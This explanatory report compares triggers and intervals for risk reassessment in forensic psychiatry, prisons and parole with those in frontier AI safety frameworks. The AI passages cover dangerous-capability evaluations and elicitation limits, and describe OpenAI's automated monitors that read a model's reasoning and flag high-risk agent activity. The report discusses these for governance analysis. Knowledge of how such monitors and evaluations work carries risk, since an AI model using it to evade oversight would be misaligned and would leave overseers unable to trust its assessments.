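# Triggers and intervals for mandatory risk reassessment in forensic practice and frontier AI frameworks

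## What reassessment is and which two regimes require it

A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a person, or an artificial intelligence (AI) model, is to cause a particular harm. A reassessment is a later judgement of the same person or model. Forensic psychiatrists, who assess and treat people with mental disorders for courts and review boards, routinely reassess their patients, and reassessment is also routine in prison and parole services. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted rules for reassessing those models. The two sets of rules developed separately and differ considerably in when they require reassessment.

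Suppose clinicians in a secure hospital rated a man's risk of violence as high a year ago. He has since finished a treatment programme and stopped using drugs, and he now seeks release. The rating describes him when he was unwell, on a locked ward and using drugs. Now suppose a developer tested a language model before launch and found that it gave a novice little help towards a biological weapon. The developer has since trained it further and connected it to a web browser and to software that runs the code it writes. The test result describes a model with fewer skills and no tools. Both assessments were sound at the time and may still be right, but nobody can tell without reassessing the man and the model.

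### What can go out of date

The Canadian Academy of Psychiatry and the Law (CAPL)'s *Canadian Guidelines for Forensic Psychiatry Assessment and Report Writing* (2021) distinguishes risk assessment from prediction. It describes a prediction as a claim that a specific event will happen at a specific time, such as rain at six this evening, which turns out right or wrong. A risk assessment identifies what raises or lowers the likelihood of an outcome over a specified period. It therefore has a subject, an outcome, a setting and a time span, and any of these can go out of date while the others still hold.

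People age, relapse, recover and lose partners, so a risk assessment of a person goes out of date even if nobody intervenes. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed until a developer trains it again, although the software around it can change overnight and users can get better at drawing results from it. An assessment of a model therefore goes out of date mostly because of something people have done. This is one reason to expect scheduled reassessment to matter more for people than for models.

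The outcome can change because a different decision-maker needs an answer. A Canadian doctor who detains a patient under mental health law asks whether the patient is a danger to others, while a review board asks whether the patient is a significant threat to the safety of the public. A report that addresses the doctor's question may not address the board's. Likewise, a model's poor results on biology tests are weak evidence about its skill at cyberattacks.

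A risk assessment applies to a particular setting and for a limited time. A rating from a locked ward concerns a man with nurses nearby and no alcohol, and a test in a plain chat window concerns a model that can only write text. *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022), a review of the most widely used violence assessment tool, notes that the tool is not meant for long-term prediction. Tests of an AI model measure what testers could get it to do on the day, and any claim about later months assumes that neither the model nor its surroundings will change.

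### How assessors judge people

Assessors use risk factors, which can be static or dynamic. Static factors, such as previous violence, do not change with treatment or effort. Dynamic factors can change, and CAPL divides them into stable ones, such as skill deficits and distorted thinking, and acute ones, such as intoxication or violent ideas.

With an actuarial tool, the assessor scores each factor by fixed rules and combines the points into a total, which places the person in a risk group. Many of these tools contain mainly historical items, so rescoring a person gives much the same total whatever they have done since. CAPL notes that such tools imply risk does not change, and that critics fault them for ignoring individual facts such as a recent loss of mobility.

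Structured professional judgement, which a group of scholars in Canada developed in the late 1990s, uses a fixed list of factors but lets the clinician decide how to weigh them. Its best-known instrument is the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20), now in its third version. Ten of its factors cover the person's history, five cover recent and current mental state, and five cover future plans and circumstances. The clinician follows seven steps, which include explaining the person's past violence and developing scenarios of how it might recur, and ends with an overall rating of low, moderate or high.

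PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) is the points-based risk assessment tool that US federal prisons use. The Department of Justice designed it to predict general and violent reoffending in the three years after release, using static items such as criminal history and dynamic ones such as taking part in education or drug treatment.

Reassessment is of little use unless ratings change when the risk does. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) summarises six studies of this. Two found that the ratings of forensic inpatients fell over time, and a third found no fall. The other three found that the likelihood of later violence rose and fell with the ratings. These results are encouraging, but five of the six studies used the tool's previous version. Assessors also have only three ratings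 for each factor (present, possibly or partially present, and not present), so a real but modest improvement can leave the rating unchanged. Minoudis and colleagues tried a seven-point scale on 225 offenders and patients in the United Kingdom and found that it predicted violence about as well as the three-point one. They did not test whether it detects change any better.

### How developers judge models

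A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and for acting on the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added safeguards.

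OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to assess what a model can do. Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests show the minimum a model can do, because testers see only what they draw out with prompts, tools and extra tuning (called elicitation), and someone more skilled may draw out more.

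Full testing takes a lot of resources, so developers also want an easier way to tell when a new model has advanced well beyond the last one they tested. One such measure is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms so that models trained by different methods can be compared on one scale. If a new method needs only half the computation to reach the same performance, then using it with twice the computation of the old run counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute. The measure covers only training, so a model that gains access to a web browser may become more dangerous with no rise in effective compute.

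### Monitoring, rescoring and revalidation

Three other activities look like reassessment, and the records of a hospital, prison or developer can easily mix them up with it.

Monitoring is the continuous collection of signs of risk. Clinicians monitor when they check a patient's mental state at each visit or order urine drug screens, but the overall judgement of risk stands until somebody revises it. OpenAI has described a similar practice for its Astra model, in which automatic monitors read the model's written reasoning wherever it acts as an agent, including in training and testing, and trigger a security response to high-risk activity. An alert may be a good reason to reassess, but a year without alerts does not replace a fresh assessment, because monitors can catch only what the patient or model has had a chance to do.

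Rescoring applies a tool, or a new version of it, to old data. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) used records to calculate what 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year would have scored on PATTERN at their first and last classifications in custody. The men's average score for general reoffending fell from 43.0 to 36.6, and people who had dropped to a lower risk category reoffended least. This research is useful, but it came too late to inform any decision about those people in prison. A developer also rescores when it runs a new grading program over stored transcripts of an old test, as does a prison system when it moves the cutpoints between risk categories. The US attorney general moved the cutpoints for PATTERN's general-reoffending scales in April 2022, so a prisoner near a cutpoint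 could have changed category that month without changing in any other way.

Revalidation is a check on the instrument. The First Step Act of 2018, the US law behind PATTERN, requires the Department of Justice to review and validate the system every year. This review tests the accuracy of the tool and does not reassess individual prisoners. In the 2019 group, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about three times in four. In an earlier review, consultants reported in January 2021 that some of the measures behind version 1.2 contained errors, and a corrected version 1.3 followed, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*. The equivalent for AI is to check whether a test still separates models that could do serious harm from models that could not. A good result supports the test but does not show whether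 any particular model has changed since its developer last tested it.

### Triggers and gates

A trigger is the condition that makes a reassessment due under a rule. A calendar trigger applies after a set time, regardless of what has happened during it. For example, Canadian review boards hold annual hearings on people a court has found unfit to stand trial or not criminally responsible, and a company's policy may call for a new risk report every few months.

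An event trigger requires reassessment when an event named in the rule occurs. HCR-20 guidance recommends reassessment at regular intervals and whenever a case changes in an important way, and *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* gives unsupervised leave as an example of such a change. For an AI model, the event might be the end of a further training run or a serious incident.

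A magnitude trigger requires reassessment when a measured quantity has moved by a stated amount from the baseline, meaning the earlier assessment, model or state of the person used for comparison. One example is a rule that calls for new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Forensic examples are harder to find, and the HCR-20 recommendation contains none. A hospital could build one on the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, a short scale for inpatients, by requiring a full review once a patient's score had risen by a certain number of points. CAPL's guidance offers some support for this idea. In daily decisions about privileges or observation, it generally gives more weight to a change from the patient's usual presentation than to the absolute level of the risk factors.

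A decision gate requires a current assessment before a particular decision can be made. US federal prisoners at minimum or low risk earn extra credit towards early release only if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments, so a single old score is not enough. OpenAI requires systems with High capability to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so it must assess systems before launch to know which ones have that capability. However, gates do not require reassessment between decisions. A patient who never applies for leave, or a model that its developer uses only internally, may go a long time without reaching one.

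Anyone writing one of these rules has to judge what counts as a material change, meaning a change that makes the earlier assessment unreliable for the decision based on it. With a calendar trigger, the rule's writer is only guessing that enough will have changed by the due date.

### Legal standing

Forensic reassessment rests largely on statute and on the right to liberty. In *Winko v. British Columbia (Forensic Psychiatric Institute)*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a review board must discharge a person absolutely unless it finds that they are a significant threat to the safety of the public. A significant threat is a real risk of physical or psychological harm from criminal conduct. Neither a minuscule risk of grave harm nor a high risk of trivial harm qualifies. The board must decide the question again at every annual hearing, so last year's finding cannot by itself justify another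 year of control, and the patient has a legal interest in a current assessment.

Courts seldom probe the assessments themselves. *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* reviews case law from seven countries since 2013 and identifies 546 cases that referred to the HCR-20. Lawyers challenged the tool in about 4 percent of them, and no court ruled the assessment inadmissible. If that is typical, much of the protection against outdated ratings has to come from rules that require new ones.

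Most triggers for reassessing AI models began as voluntary company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original policy of September 2023 as a "public commitment". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four joined later. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of those frameworks covered when or how often to test, while those from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

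Companies that set their own reassessment triggers can change them. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in May 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is version 3.4. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Legislation has started to narrow this freedom. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes a company's promises legally binding but still lets the company decide much of what to promise. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers. Under *Winko*, a patient can insist on a current finding because his own liberty depends on it, but neither instrument gives anyone a comparable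 position. The public has the most to gain from timely reassessment of a model, while the developer pays for the tests and for any delay to a launch.

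## Intervals fixed by the calendar

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to write into a rule and to check. The reassessment falls due whether or not anyone has shown that a patient has recovered or that a model has become more capable. This helps when the people responsible have reasons to delay, for example because a hospital is short of psychologists or a developer is preparing a launch. The length of the interval is still a guess, though studies of how long ratings stay accurate can help to check it.

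Rules with the same interval can also require very different amounts of work. Some require new tests, some require a new judgement that may be based on old tests, and some require only a report.

### Secure hospitals

The standard for secure psychiatric units in the United Kingdom is an HCR-20 assessment within three months of admission and an update every six months. *Practicalities of HCR-20 implementation within secure psychiatric services* (Beazley, Carter and colleagues, 2017) traces this standard to government guidance, the quality standards of the Royal College of Psychiatrists and the National Health Service's commissioning standards. It applied to all secure services, including low-secure ones. Because these are professional and commissioning standards, they lack the statutory force of the annual hearing for Canadian patients.

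Beazley and colleagues estimate that a first HCR-20 takes an experienced clinician at least two full days, mostly spent finding, reading and summarising old records. An update takes a few hours. The clinician adds what has happened since the last report, re-rates the patient's recent mental state, and redoes the risk management items from the beginning, because they concern the team's current plans. The six-month update therefore requires a new judgement, but not necessarily a new interview. Beazley and colleagues did not routinely interview patients separately for the HCR-20, since the assessor usually knew them already from clinical work.

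How the clinician writes the update affects whether anyone can see change. Appending new ratings to the old ones keeps a record of how they have changed, but the report grows every six months and an early mistake can remain in it for years. Amending the old text keeps the report short but makes earlier ratings harder to find. Beazley and colleagues suggest appending for the historical items and amending for the clinical ones. For reassessment this seems backwards, since the clinical items are the ones expected to change, and Beazley and colleagues themselves note that appending shows those changes best.

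When reassessment falls on a regular date, teams are also tempted to fit it into a meeting they already hold. Care-plan reviews also typically happen every six months, and a few clinicians tried scoring the HCR-20 in them. They found that even a well-run meeting would become considerably longer, and they warn strongly against using a ward round, which is shorter still. When they trained more staff to write HCR-20 reports, some of the practice reports were careful, but others looked rushed or left out basic details. Their account is based on experience rather than an audit and gives no figures for late updates, but it shows how a unit could meet every date with poor assessments.

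### Federal prisons

The First Step Act, codified in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a risk reassessment at least once a year for any prisoner who successfully takes part in programmes. A prisoner at medium or high risk with less than five years to the projected release date must receive "more frequent" reassessments, but the statute does not specify how often. If a reassessment shows a change in risk or needs, the Federal Bureau of Prisons must update its determination and reassign the prisoner to suitable programmes. Another provision requires periodic reassessment of every prisoner without specifying an interval.

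The Bureau's own policy fills the gap with an interval of 180 days, or 90 days once a prisoner is within twelve months of projected release. *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that these are the intervals for programme review meetings, under a policy dating from May 2014, four years before the Act. Congress singled out higher-risk prisoners with less than five years left, whereas the Bureau shortens the interval for everyone in the last year, whatever their risk. A high-risk prisoner with four years to go therefore has the same 180-day interval as a minimum-risk prisoner with twenty. The Bureau can still say that it meets the statute, since every 180 days is more frequent than once a year, but higher-risk prisoners don't get the extra attention that Congress wanted for them.

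The scheduled reassessment is very different from an HCR-20 update. Since August 2021, staff have used a tool that, at the press of a button, pulls data from SENTRY, the Bureau's case management system, and calculates the risk score. Before that, they calculated scores by hand. The new score is a reassessment because it uses the person's current records, but it involves no interview or clinical judgement. Its accuracy also depends on those records. GAO found inaccurate data on programme participation, which Bureau officials attributed to entry errors. Such errors can affect scores because completing certain programmes lowers a prisoner's score.

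Some of the change the tool picks up comes only from the passage of time. PATTERN gives a man 28 points for his age if he is 26 to 29, and 21 points if he is 30 to 40. On the scale for general reoffending, men with 6 to 39 points are low risk and men with 40 to 54 are medium risk. A 29-year-old with 45 points will therefore drop to 38 points and low risk when he turns 30, if nothing else in his file has changed, but his official category stays at medium until someone recalculates his score. A calendar trigger suits this kind of change well because no event would prompt a reassessment.

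### Reviews of detention and parole

Courts and parole boards have their own calendars, and these show how much the choice of interval depends on whose interests the rule protects.

Section 67e of the German Criminal Code requires a court to review a person's detention at least every six months in an addiction treatment facility and every year in a psychiatric hospital. For preventive detention, which follows a completed prison sentence, the limit is one year, or nine months once the person has been held for ten years. The shorter interval makes sense as a protection of liberty, because the state needs stronger reasons to detain someone the longer it has held them. It is harder to explain by changes in risk, which probably do not happen faster in the eleventh year than in the second.

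Under Marsy's Law, which California voters passed in 2008, a prisoner denied parole waits fifteen years for the next hearing by default. The parole board can set ten years only if it finds clear and convincing evidence that public and victim safety does not require longer, and it can also set seven, five or three years. A prisoner may ask for an earlier hearing if circumstances change. In England and Wales, the Crime (Sentences) Act 1997 lets a life prisoner who has served the minimum term require a new referral to the Parole Board two years after the board disposed of the last one.

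All three laws fix the date when the court or board must reach a new judgement, but they set no date for a new HCR-20 or any other clinical assessment. A current hearing can therefore rely on an old report unless another rule prevents it.

### AI developers

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required new tests every three months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment, including new tests, after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, meaning further tuning and better ways of getting results from a finished model. The time intervals were a substitute for measuring how much these enhancements added to a model's capabilities, which nobody could do well.

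Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, used a similar hybrid. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Read literally, the three-month interval would not run while nobody was fine-tuning the model. Forensic intervals all keep running when a patient is not being treated, because the patient still ages.

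Anthropic's first policy paired its three-month interval with a safety margin. Testers had to show that a model was far enough below a dangerous level of capability to stay below it through a further sixfold scale-up. This makes sense because each result has to allow for what could happen before the next test. Forensic rules have no such margin, so a rating of moderate risk holds until the next review, however close the patient was to high risk.

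The company adopted a different kind of schedule in 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy introduced Risk Reports, and version 3.4 requires one every three to six months. Each covers all publicly deployed models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For every model, the report must set out the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, assess the remaining risk from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer then approve the report. Each report requires a new judgement about risk, but the policy does not require the company to rerun its tests, so the evidence on an unchanged model may date from the model's launch. The company also does not have to issue a new report with each release; separate updates outside the regular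 cycle cover some releases.

A Risk Report can also be slightly out of date when it is published. Version 3.4 allows the coverage date, the day whose models and practices the report describes, to fall up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explains that this makes it easier to be thorough without working in very recent changes at short notice. If the next report then takes the full six months, the public could by then be relying on a description about seven months old. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

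Outside review came later still, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By then, 113 days had passed since the coverage date, and nearly half of the six months allowed before the next report was gone.

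The legal rules for AI set dates mainly for paperwork. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. The developer must justify again why it considers the risk acceptable, which requires a new judgement but not necessarily new tests. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks, though not any particular model, at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing new to summarise.

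| Rule | Interval | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| UK secure services (as of 2017) | Three months from admission, then every six months | New judgement |
| First Step Act | At least yearly for programme participants; more often for medium or high risk with under five years left | New assessment of risk, method left open |
| US Bureau of Prisons policy | 180 days; 90 days in the last year | New score from stored records |
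| German Criminal Code, section 67e | Six months, nine months or a year, by type and length of detention | New court decision |
| California parole (Marsy's Law) | 15 years by default; 10, 7, 5 or 3 if the board so finds | New hearing and decision |
| Parole Board, life prisoners past the minimum term | Two years from the last referral's disposal, if the prisoner requires it | New review and decision |
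| Anthropic, 2023 | Three months | New tests |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Six months of post-training enhancements | New tests |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Three months of fine-tuning progress | New tests |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months | New judgement and report |
| EU Code of Practice | Six months, with exceptions | Updated report with renewed justification |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment made |

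The intervals for AI models are mostly shorter than the forensic ones, as one would hope for a technology that changes so fast. But the newer AI rules require less at each deadline than the policies of 2023 and 2024 did. A developer could meet all the current deadlines in the table without running any new tests on a model it had already released.

### Whether the Bureau of Prisons meets its deadlines

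The figures for US federal prisons are unusually reliable because GAO had records on all 57,902 people in its sample, who entered a Bureau of Prisons facility between June 2022 and March 2024. Of the 56,361 who stayed long enough to need a first risk reassessment, 99.6 percent (all but 199) had one within 365 days. The rate was 99.8 percent for second and third reassessments.

Staff met the Bureau's own limits much less often. They completed first reassessments on time for 70 to 79 percent of people, depending on whether they were reassessing the risk score or one of ten separate needs, such as work and mental health. This share fell in later rounds. For the recreation and fitness need, for example, it fell from 79 percent at the first reassessment to 69 percent at the second and 66 percent at the third.

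The statutory figure of 99.6 percent is so high in large part because the legal limit is much looser than the working target. A prison that aims for 180 days can miss that target by six months and still satisfy the Act. Setting a tight target inside a looser legal limit is sensible, but it makes the statutory figure weak evidence of punctuality.

How late the reassessments were depended on how long people had left to serve. Where the 180-day limit applied, most late reassessments were no more than 30 days overdue, which looks like an ordinary backlog. In the last year of a sentence, where the limit is 90 days, late risk reassessments were most often 61 to 90 days overdue. Staff completed these 151 to 180 days after the initial assessment, within the 180-day limit that no longer applied. GAO calculated that the Bureau would have met a 180-day limit for 67 to 79 percent of the reassessments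 that missed the 90-day one.

Staff attributed the lateness to SENTRY, which does not show when a prisoner moves from the 180-day interval to the 90-day one, and they have to work out the next meeting date by hand and type it in. They also described pressing the button and finding that the system had recorded nothing, although the Bureau's central office said it had since fixed most such faults. Some of the lateness may come from the way GAO grouped people. It appears to have used the time left at the reassessment, so a prisoner who entered his last year between two meetings could count as late even though the date of his next meeting was correct when staff set it. But more than 7,000 people in their last year had a late first risk reassessment, and the missing prompt in SENTRY seems more likely to be the main cause.

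The delays affect the people closest to release, for whom they matter most. An eligible prisoner normally earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days, plus 5 more that depend on two consecutive assessments. If the second assessment is 90 days late and the higher rate starts only then, the prisoner loses up to 15 days of credit. GAO notes the general problem but does not quantify it.

The deadline for initial assessments conflicted with the deadline for calculating sentences. Staff had 28 days from a prisoner's arrival to complete the risk assessment and met this deadline for about 75 percent of the sample. But they could not begin until another office had calculated the sentence, and that office had up to 60 days from the decision on where the prisoner would serve it. Staff at all four prisons that GAO visited blamed missing sentence calculations for the delays, although GAO did not test this.

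The Bureau plans to fix late reassessments by automating them. A monthly process would record a new reassessment for every prisoner whose records had changed in the previous month. This would in effect replace the calendar trigger with an event trigger, and it is feasible only because a new PATTERN score takes almost no effort to produce. Officials first expected the process to be running in September 2023. In December 2025 they said that work would begin after SENTRY was replaced, which they expected in September 2026.

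### Anthropic's late evaluations and longer interval

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes the company's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and it wrote that the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. The new policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation" and clarified its earlier definition, which the company called ambiguous. According to the changelog, the three-month cadence had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

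This worry has some merit, because a rushed test makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error. A company could easily learn more from two thorough rounds a year than from four hurried ones. The same review provides some support for the worry, since it reports that certain evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.

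Still, the evidence does not justify doubling the interval. Anthropic says three extra days were enough to improve the tests, which supports a grace period of a week or two. The review does not say that lack of time caused the missing techniques, and neither technique takes especially long to add. Anthropic could also have kept a short set of tests every three months and run the full set every six. It may have had good reasons to reject that option, but it did not give them.

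When Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in its 2024 policy, it also replaced the fixed sixfold safety margin with informal estimates of how capabilities would grow. A longer interval calls for a larger margin, because a model has more time to improve before anyone tests it again. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that current techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. Those limits are a fair reason to drop a number that nobody could verify, but they are also a reason to test more often rather than less.

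The objection that Anthropic relaxed its rule after breaking it is therefore partly right. The breach itself was trivial. It lasted three days, far less than the Bureau's delays, and the company disclosed it without an auditor requiring it to, judging that the lapse had posed minimal risk. But the precedent should worry outsiders. The company that missed the deadline also set the new one, and a rule that can be relaxed at the first difficulty will not restrain a developer under real commercial pressure. The Bureau missed its 90-day limit thousands of times but kept it, and it has no power to relax the statutory year.

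The 2026 rewrite revived the same argument on a larger scale. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that the company broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly takes the other side. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

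GovAI's principle supports an interval long enough for testers to do good work, and six months may well be long enough. The principle does not show that three months was unworkable, since Anthropic missed that deadline by only three days.

The current range of three to six months is in effect a six-month limit, because nothing happens if the company passes the three-month mark. Anthropic appears to have met this limit in the first cycle, since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and the August report followed 171 days later. According to The Next Web, that report gave a less favourable safety verdict than the February one, so the scheduled reassessment did at least lead to a different judgement. The policy provides for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could catch a late report but does not assess substantive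 outcomes, and Anthropic still chooses the length of the interval.

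## How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Secure hospitals, federal prisons and AI developers all use reassessment intervals of about six months. Forensic researchers have tested whether that interval is suitable for people. They rate the risk posed by each person in a group, record who later becomes violent or reoffends, and compare how well older and newer ratings predict those outcomes. A six-month interval has good support if ratings become noticeably less accurate after six months and a new rating restores the accuracy.

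### Six months and the HCR-20

Picchioni, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *The predictive validity and temporal characteristics of the HCR-20v3 for inpatient violence*, followed 210 forensic inpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder for twelve months. The HCR-20 was good at identifying patients at low risk. Its scores, especially the total score, predicted violence well for the first six months and less well after that. A second rating at six months predicted violence in the following months better than the first rating did. Picchioni and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment every six months.

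This is good evidence that a six-month-old rating is worth replacing, but it doesn't show that six months is the best interval. The study appears to belong to a European project whose protocol, *European violence risk and mental disorders (EU-VIORMED)*, set the second rating at six months because that was "the accepted upper limit of its window of validity". Because the rating was repeated only once, the study couldn't show whether a new rating at three or four months would have helped as much. The protocol also set the sample size at 200 to detect a small association between scores and violence. Detecting a difference in accuracy between two ratings generally takes more people.

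Discharge could explain part of the decline. The protocol required staff to report violence every three months, but once a patient had left hospital, the researchers had to try to get this information from the supervising clinician. More patients will have left by the second half of the year, so the later records may be less complete. But incomplete records would make any rating look less accurate, and the second rating still did better than the first.

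Other studies of the HCR-20 have mixed results. Most report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Strength-based assessment for future violence risk*, a retrospective study of forensic inpatients in Japan, reports an AUC for the HCR-20 of 0.79 for the first six months after admission and 0.67 for the first twelve. The margins of error were wide (0.69 to 0.90 and 0.54 to 0.80), so the true decline could be much smaller or larger. Over the same periods, the AUC of the SAPROF (Structured Assessment of Protective Factors), which rates things that make violence less likely, fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85. Two assessments of the same patient on the same day may therefore go out of date at different speeds.

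Among patients discharged from medium-secure hospitals in the United Kingdom, the HCR-20 predicted violence in the community almost as accurately at twelve months as at six. *Introduction to the Special Issue of the HCR-20 Version 3* gives AUCs of 0.73 at six months after discharge and 0.70 at twelve, so an HCR-20 assessment does not always go out of date after six months. Accuracy may have held up in this group because the assessors rated the items on future plans with life outside hospital in mind.

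In *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*, a study of women in Australian prisons, total scores on the HCR-20 had almost no relation to later violent offending. Many of the women had been assessed long before release. The historical items alone predicted violence better, as one would expect if the clinical and future items had gone out of date in prison while the women's histories stayed the same. But only 54 women had a total score, and the tool may simply have worked poorly for them.

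In the same study, the AUC for the historical items was 0.77 at 30 days after release and 0.83 at 90 days, but only 0.63 to 0.64 from 180 days onwards. These items describe the past, so they cannot go out of date in the usual sense. Accuracy can fall over a long follow-up even if the rating still describes the person correctly, because chance and new circumstances have more time to affect the outcome. To show that a rating has gone out of date, researchers need to compare how well it and a newer rating predict the same later events.

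### How much ratings change in a month or two

Blanchard's *Dynamic Risk Factors in Violence Risk Assessment* (2013) measured how quickly risk ratings change. Trained psychology students in British Columbia rated 216 psychiatric patients and offenders up to six times, about six weeks apart on average. They used the dynamic scales of the HCR-20's second version and the START (Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability), which rates 20 changeable factors as both strengths and vulnerabilities.

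Within 30 days, 72 percent of scores on the HCR-20's clinical scale had changed, and after 60 days or more, 80 percent had. On its risk management scale, the share rose from 68 to 80 percent. On the START scales, around nine in ten scores had changed by the next rating, regardless of the gap between ratings. Most of the HCR-20 changes were one or two points, though, and across all four scales only 5 to 7 percent of repeat ratings differed by more than measurement error could easily explain.

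The larger changes after two months are limited evidence about timing, because only 95 of the 622 pairs of ratings were that far apart and Blanchard did not assign people to longer or shorter gaps. The plan was to see everyone monthly, so many of the long gaps probably involved people who were hard to reach, and they may have been doing worse. Consistent with this, clinical scores improved more often than they worsened (44 percent against 28) when ratings were less than 60 days apart, but worsened slightly more often than they improved (41 percent against 39) after longer gaps. People who completed all six ratings had started with lower clinical scores, so the study probably understates how unsettled the whole group was.

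An updated score is useful only if it predicts later violence better than the old one. Blanchard (2021), in *Risk State and Purportedly Dynamic Risk Factors*, found that many of the dynamic ratings predicted violence even after accounting for the person's first rating. But the amount of change predicted violence for very few items. Someone who had improved by three points was not clearly safer than their current score implied.

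### Whether the newest rating predicts best

Research on parole gives a clearer answer because parole officers rate the same people far more often than hospitals do. *Reassessment improves prediction of criminal recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) analysed 68,667 assessments of 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand, an average of about twenty each. Later ratings improved prediction over the first one. The most recent rating also fitted the data better than the average of the earlier ones, so the improvement did not come simply from having more measurements.

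*An Investigation of How Change in Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors*, a thesis on 966 high-risk men on parole in New Zealand, found much the same. The latest rating predicted imminent reoffending significantly better than one from shortly after release. Averaging several ratings or measuring how much each man had changed did not clearly improve on it. Someone deciding how closely to supervise a parolee this week should therefore use the latest rating in place of earlier ones. A man whose risk has fallen to moderate needs similar supervision to one whose risk was always moderate, at least in the short term.

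Lee, Babchishin and colleagues studied how soon a rating needs replacing in *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, using two tools for men who have committed sexual offences. The ACUTE-2007 has seven items on things that can change within days, such as access to victims, and adds five to ten minutes to an ordinary supervision meeting. The STABLE-2007 has thirteen items on more lasting problems, such as impulsivity, and usually needs an interview of 90 to 120 minutes. The study's two samples were 795 men from the project that developed the tools and 4,221 men under routine supervision in British Columbia.

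They measured accuracy with Harrell's C, the chance that, of two randomly chosen men, the one with the higher score reoffends first. It is close to the AUC. The table gives the British Columbia results for any reoffending, including breaches of supervision conditions. Each column counts only reoffending within the stated number of days after a rating.

| Tool | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 120 days | 180 days |
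|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-2007 | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.697 | 0.680 |
| STABLE-2007 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.700 | 0.696 |

Both tools predicted the near future best. The STABLE-2007 lost more accuracy than the ACUTE-2007, although Lee and colleagues had expected it to decline more slowly because it measures lasting problems. This may be because the columns count different offences. For offences within 30 days of a STABLE-2007 rating, a man's first rating scored 0.745 and an updated one 0.746, so these early offences were apparently easier to predict from any rating, old or new. However, half the men had no more than two STABLE-2007 ratings, so for many of them the first and newest ratings were probably the same.

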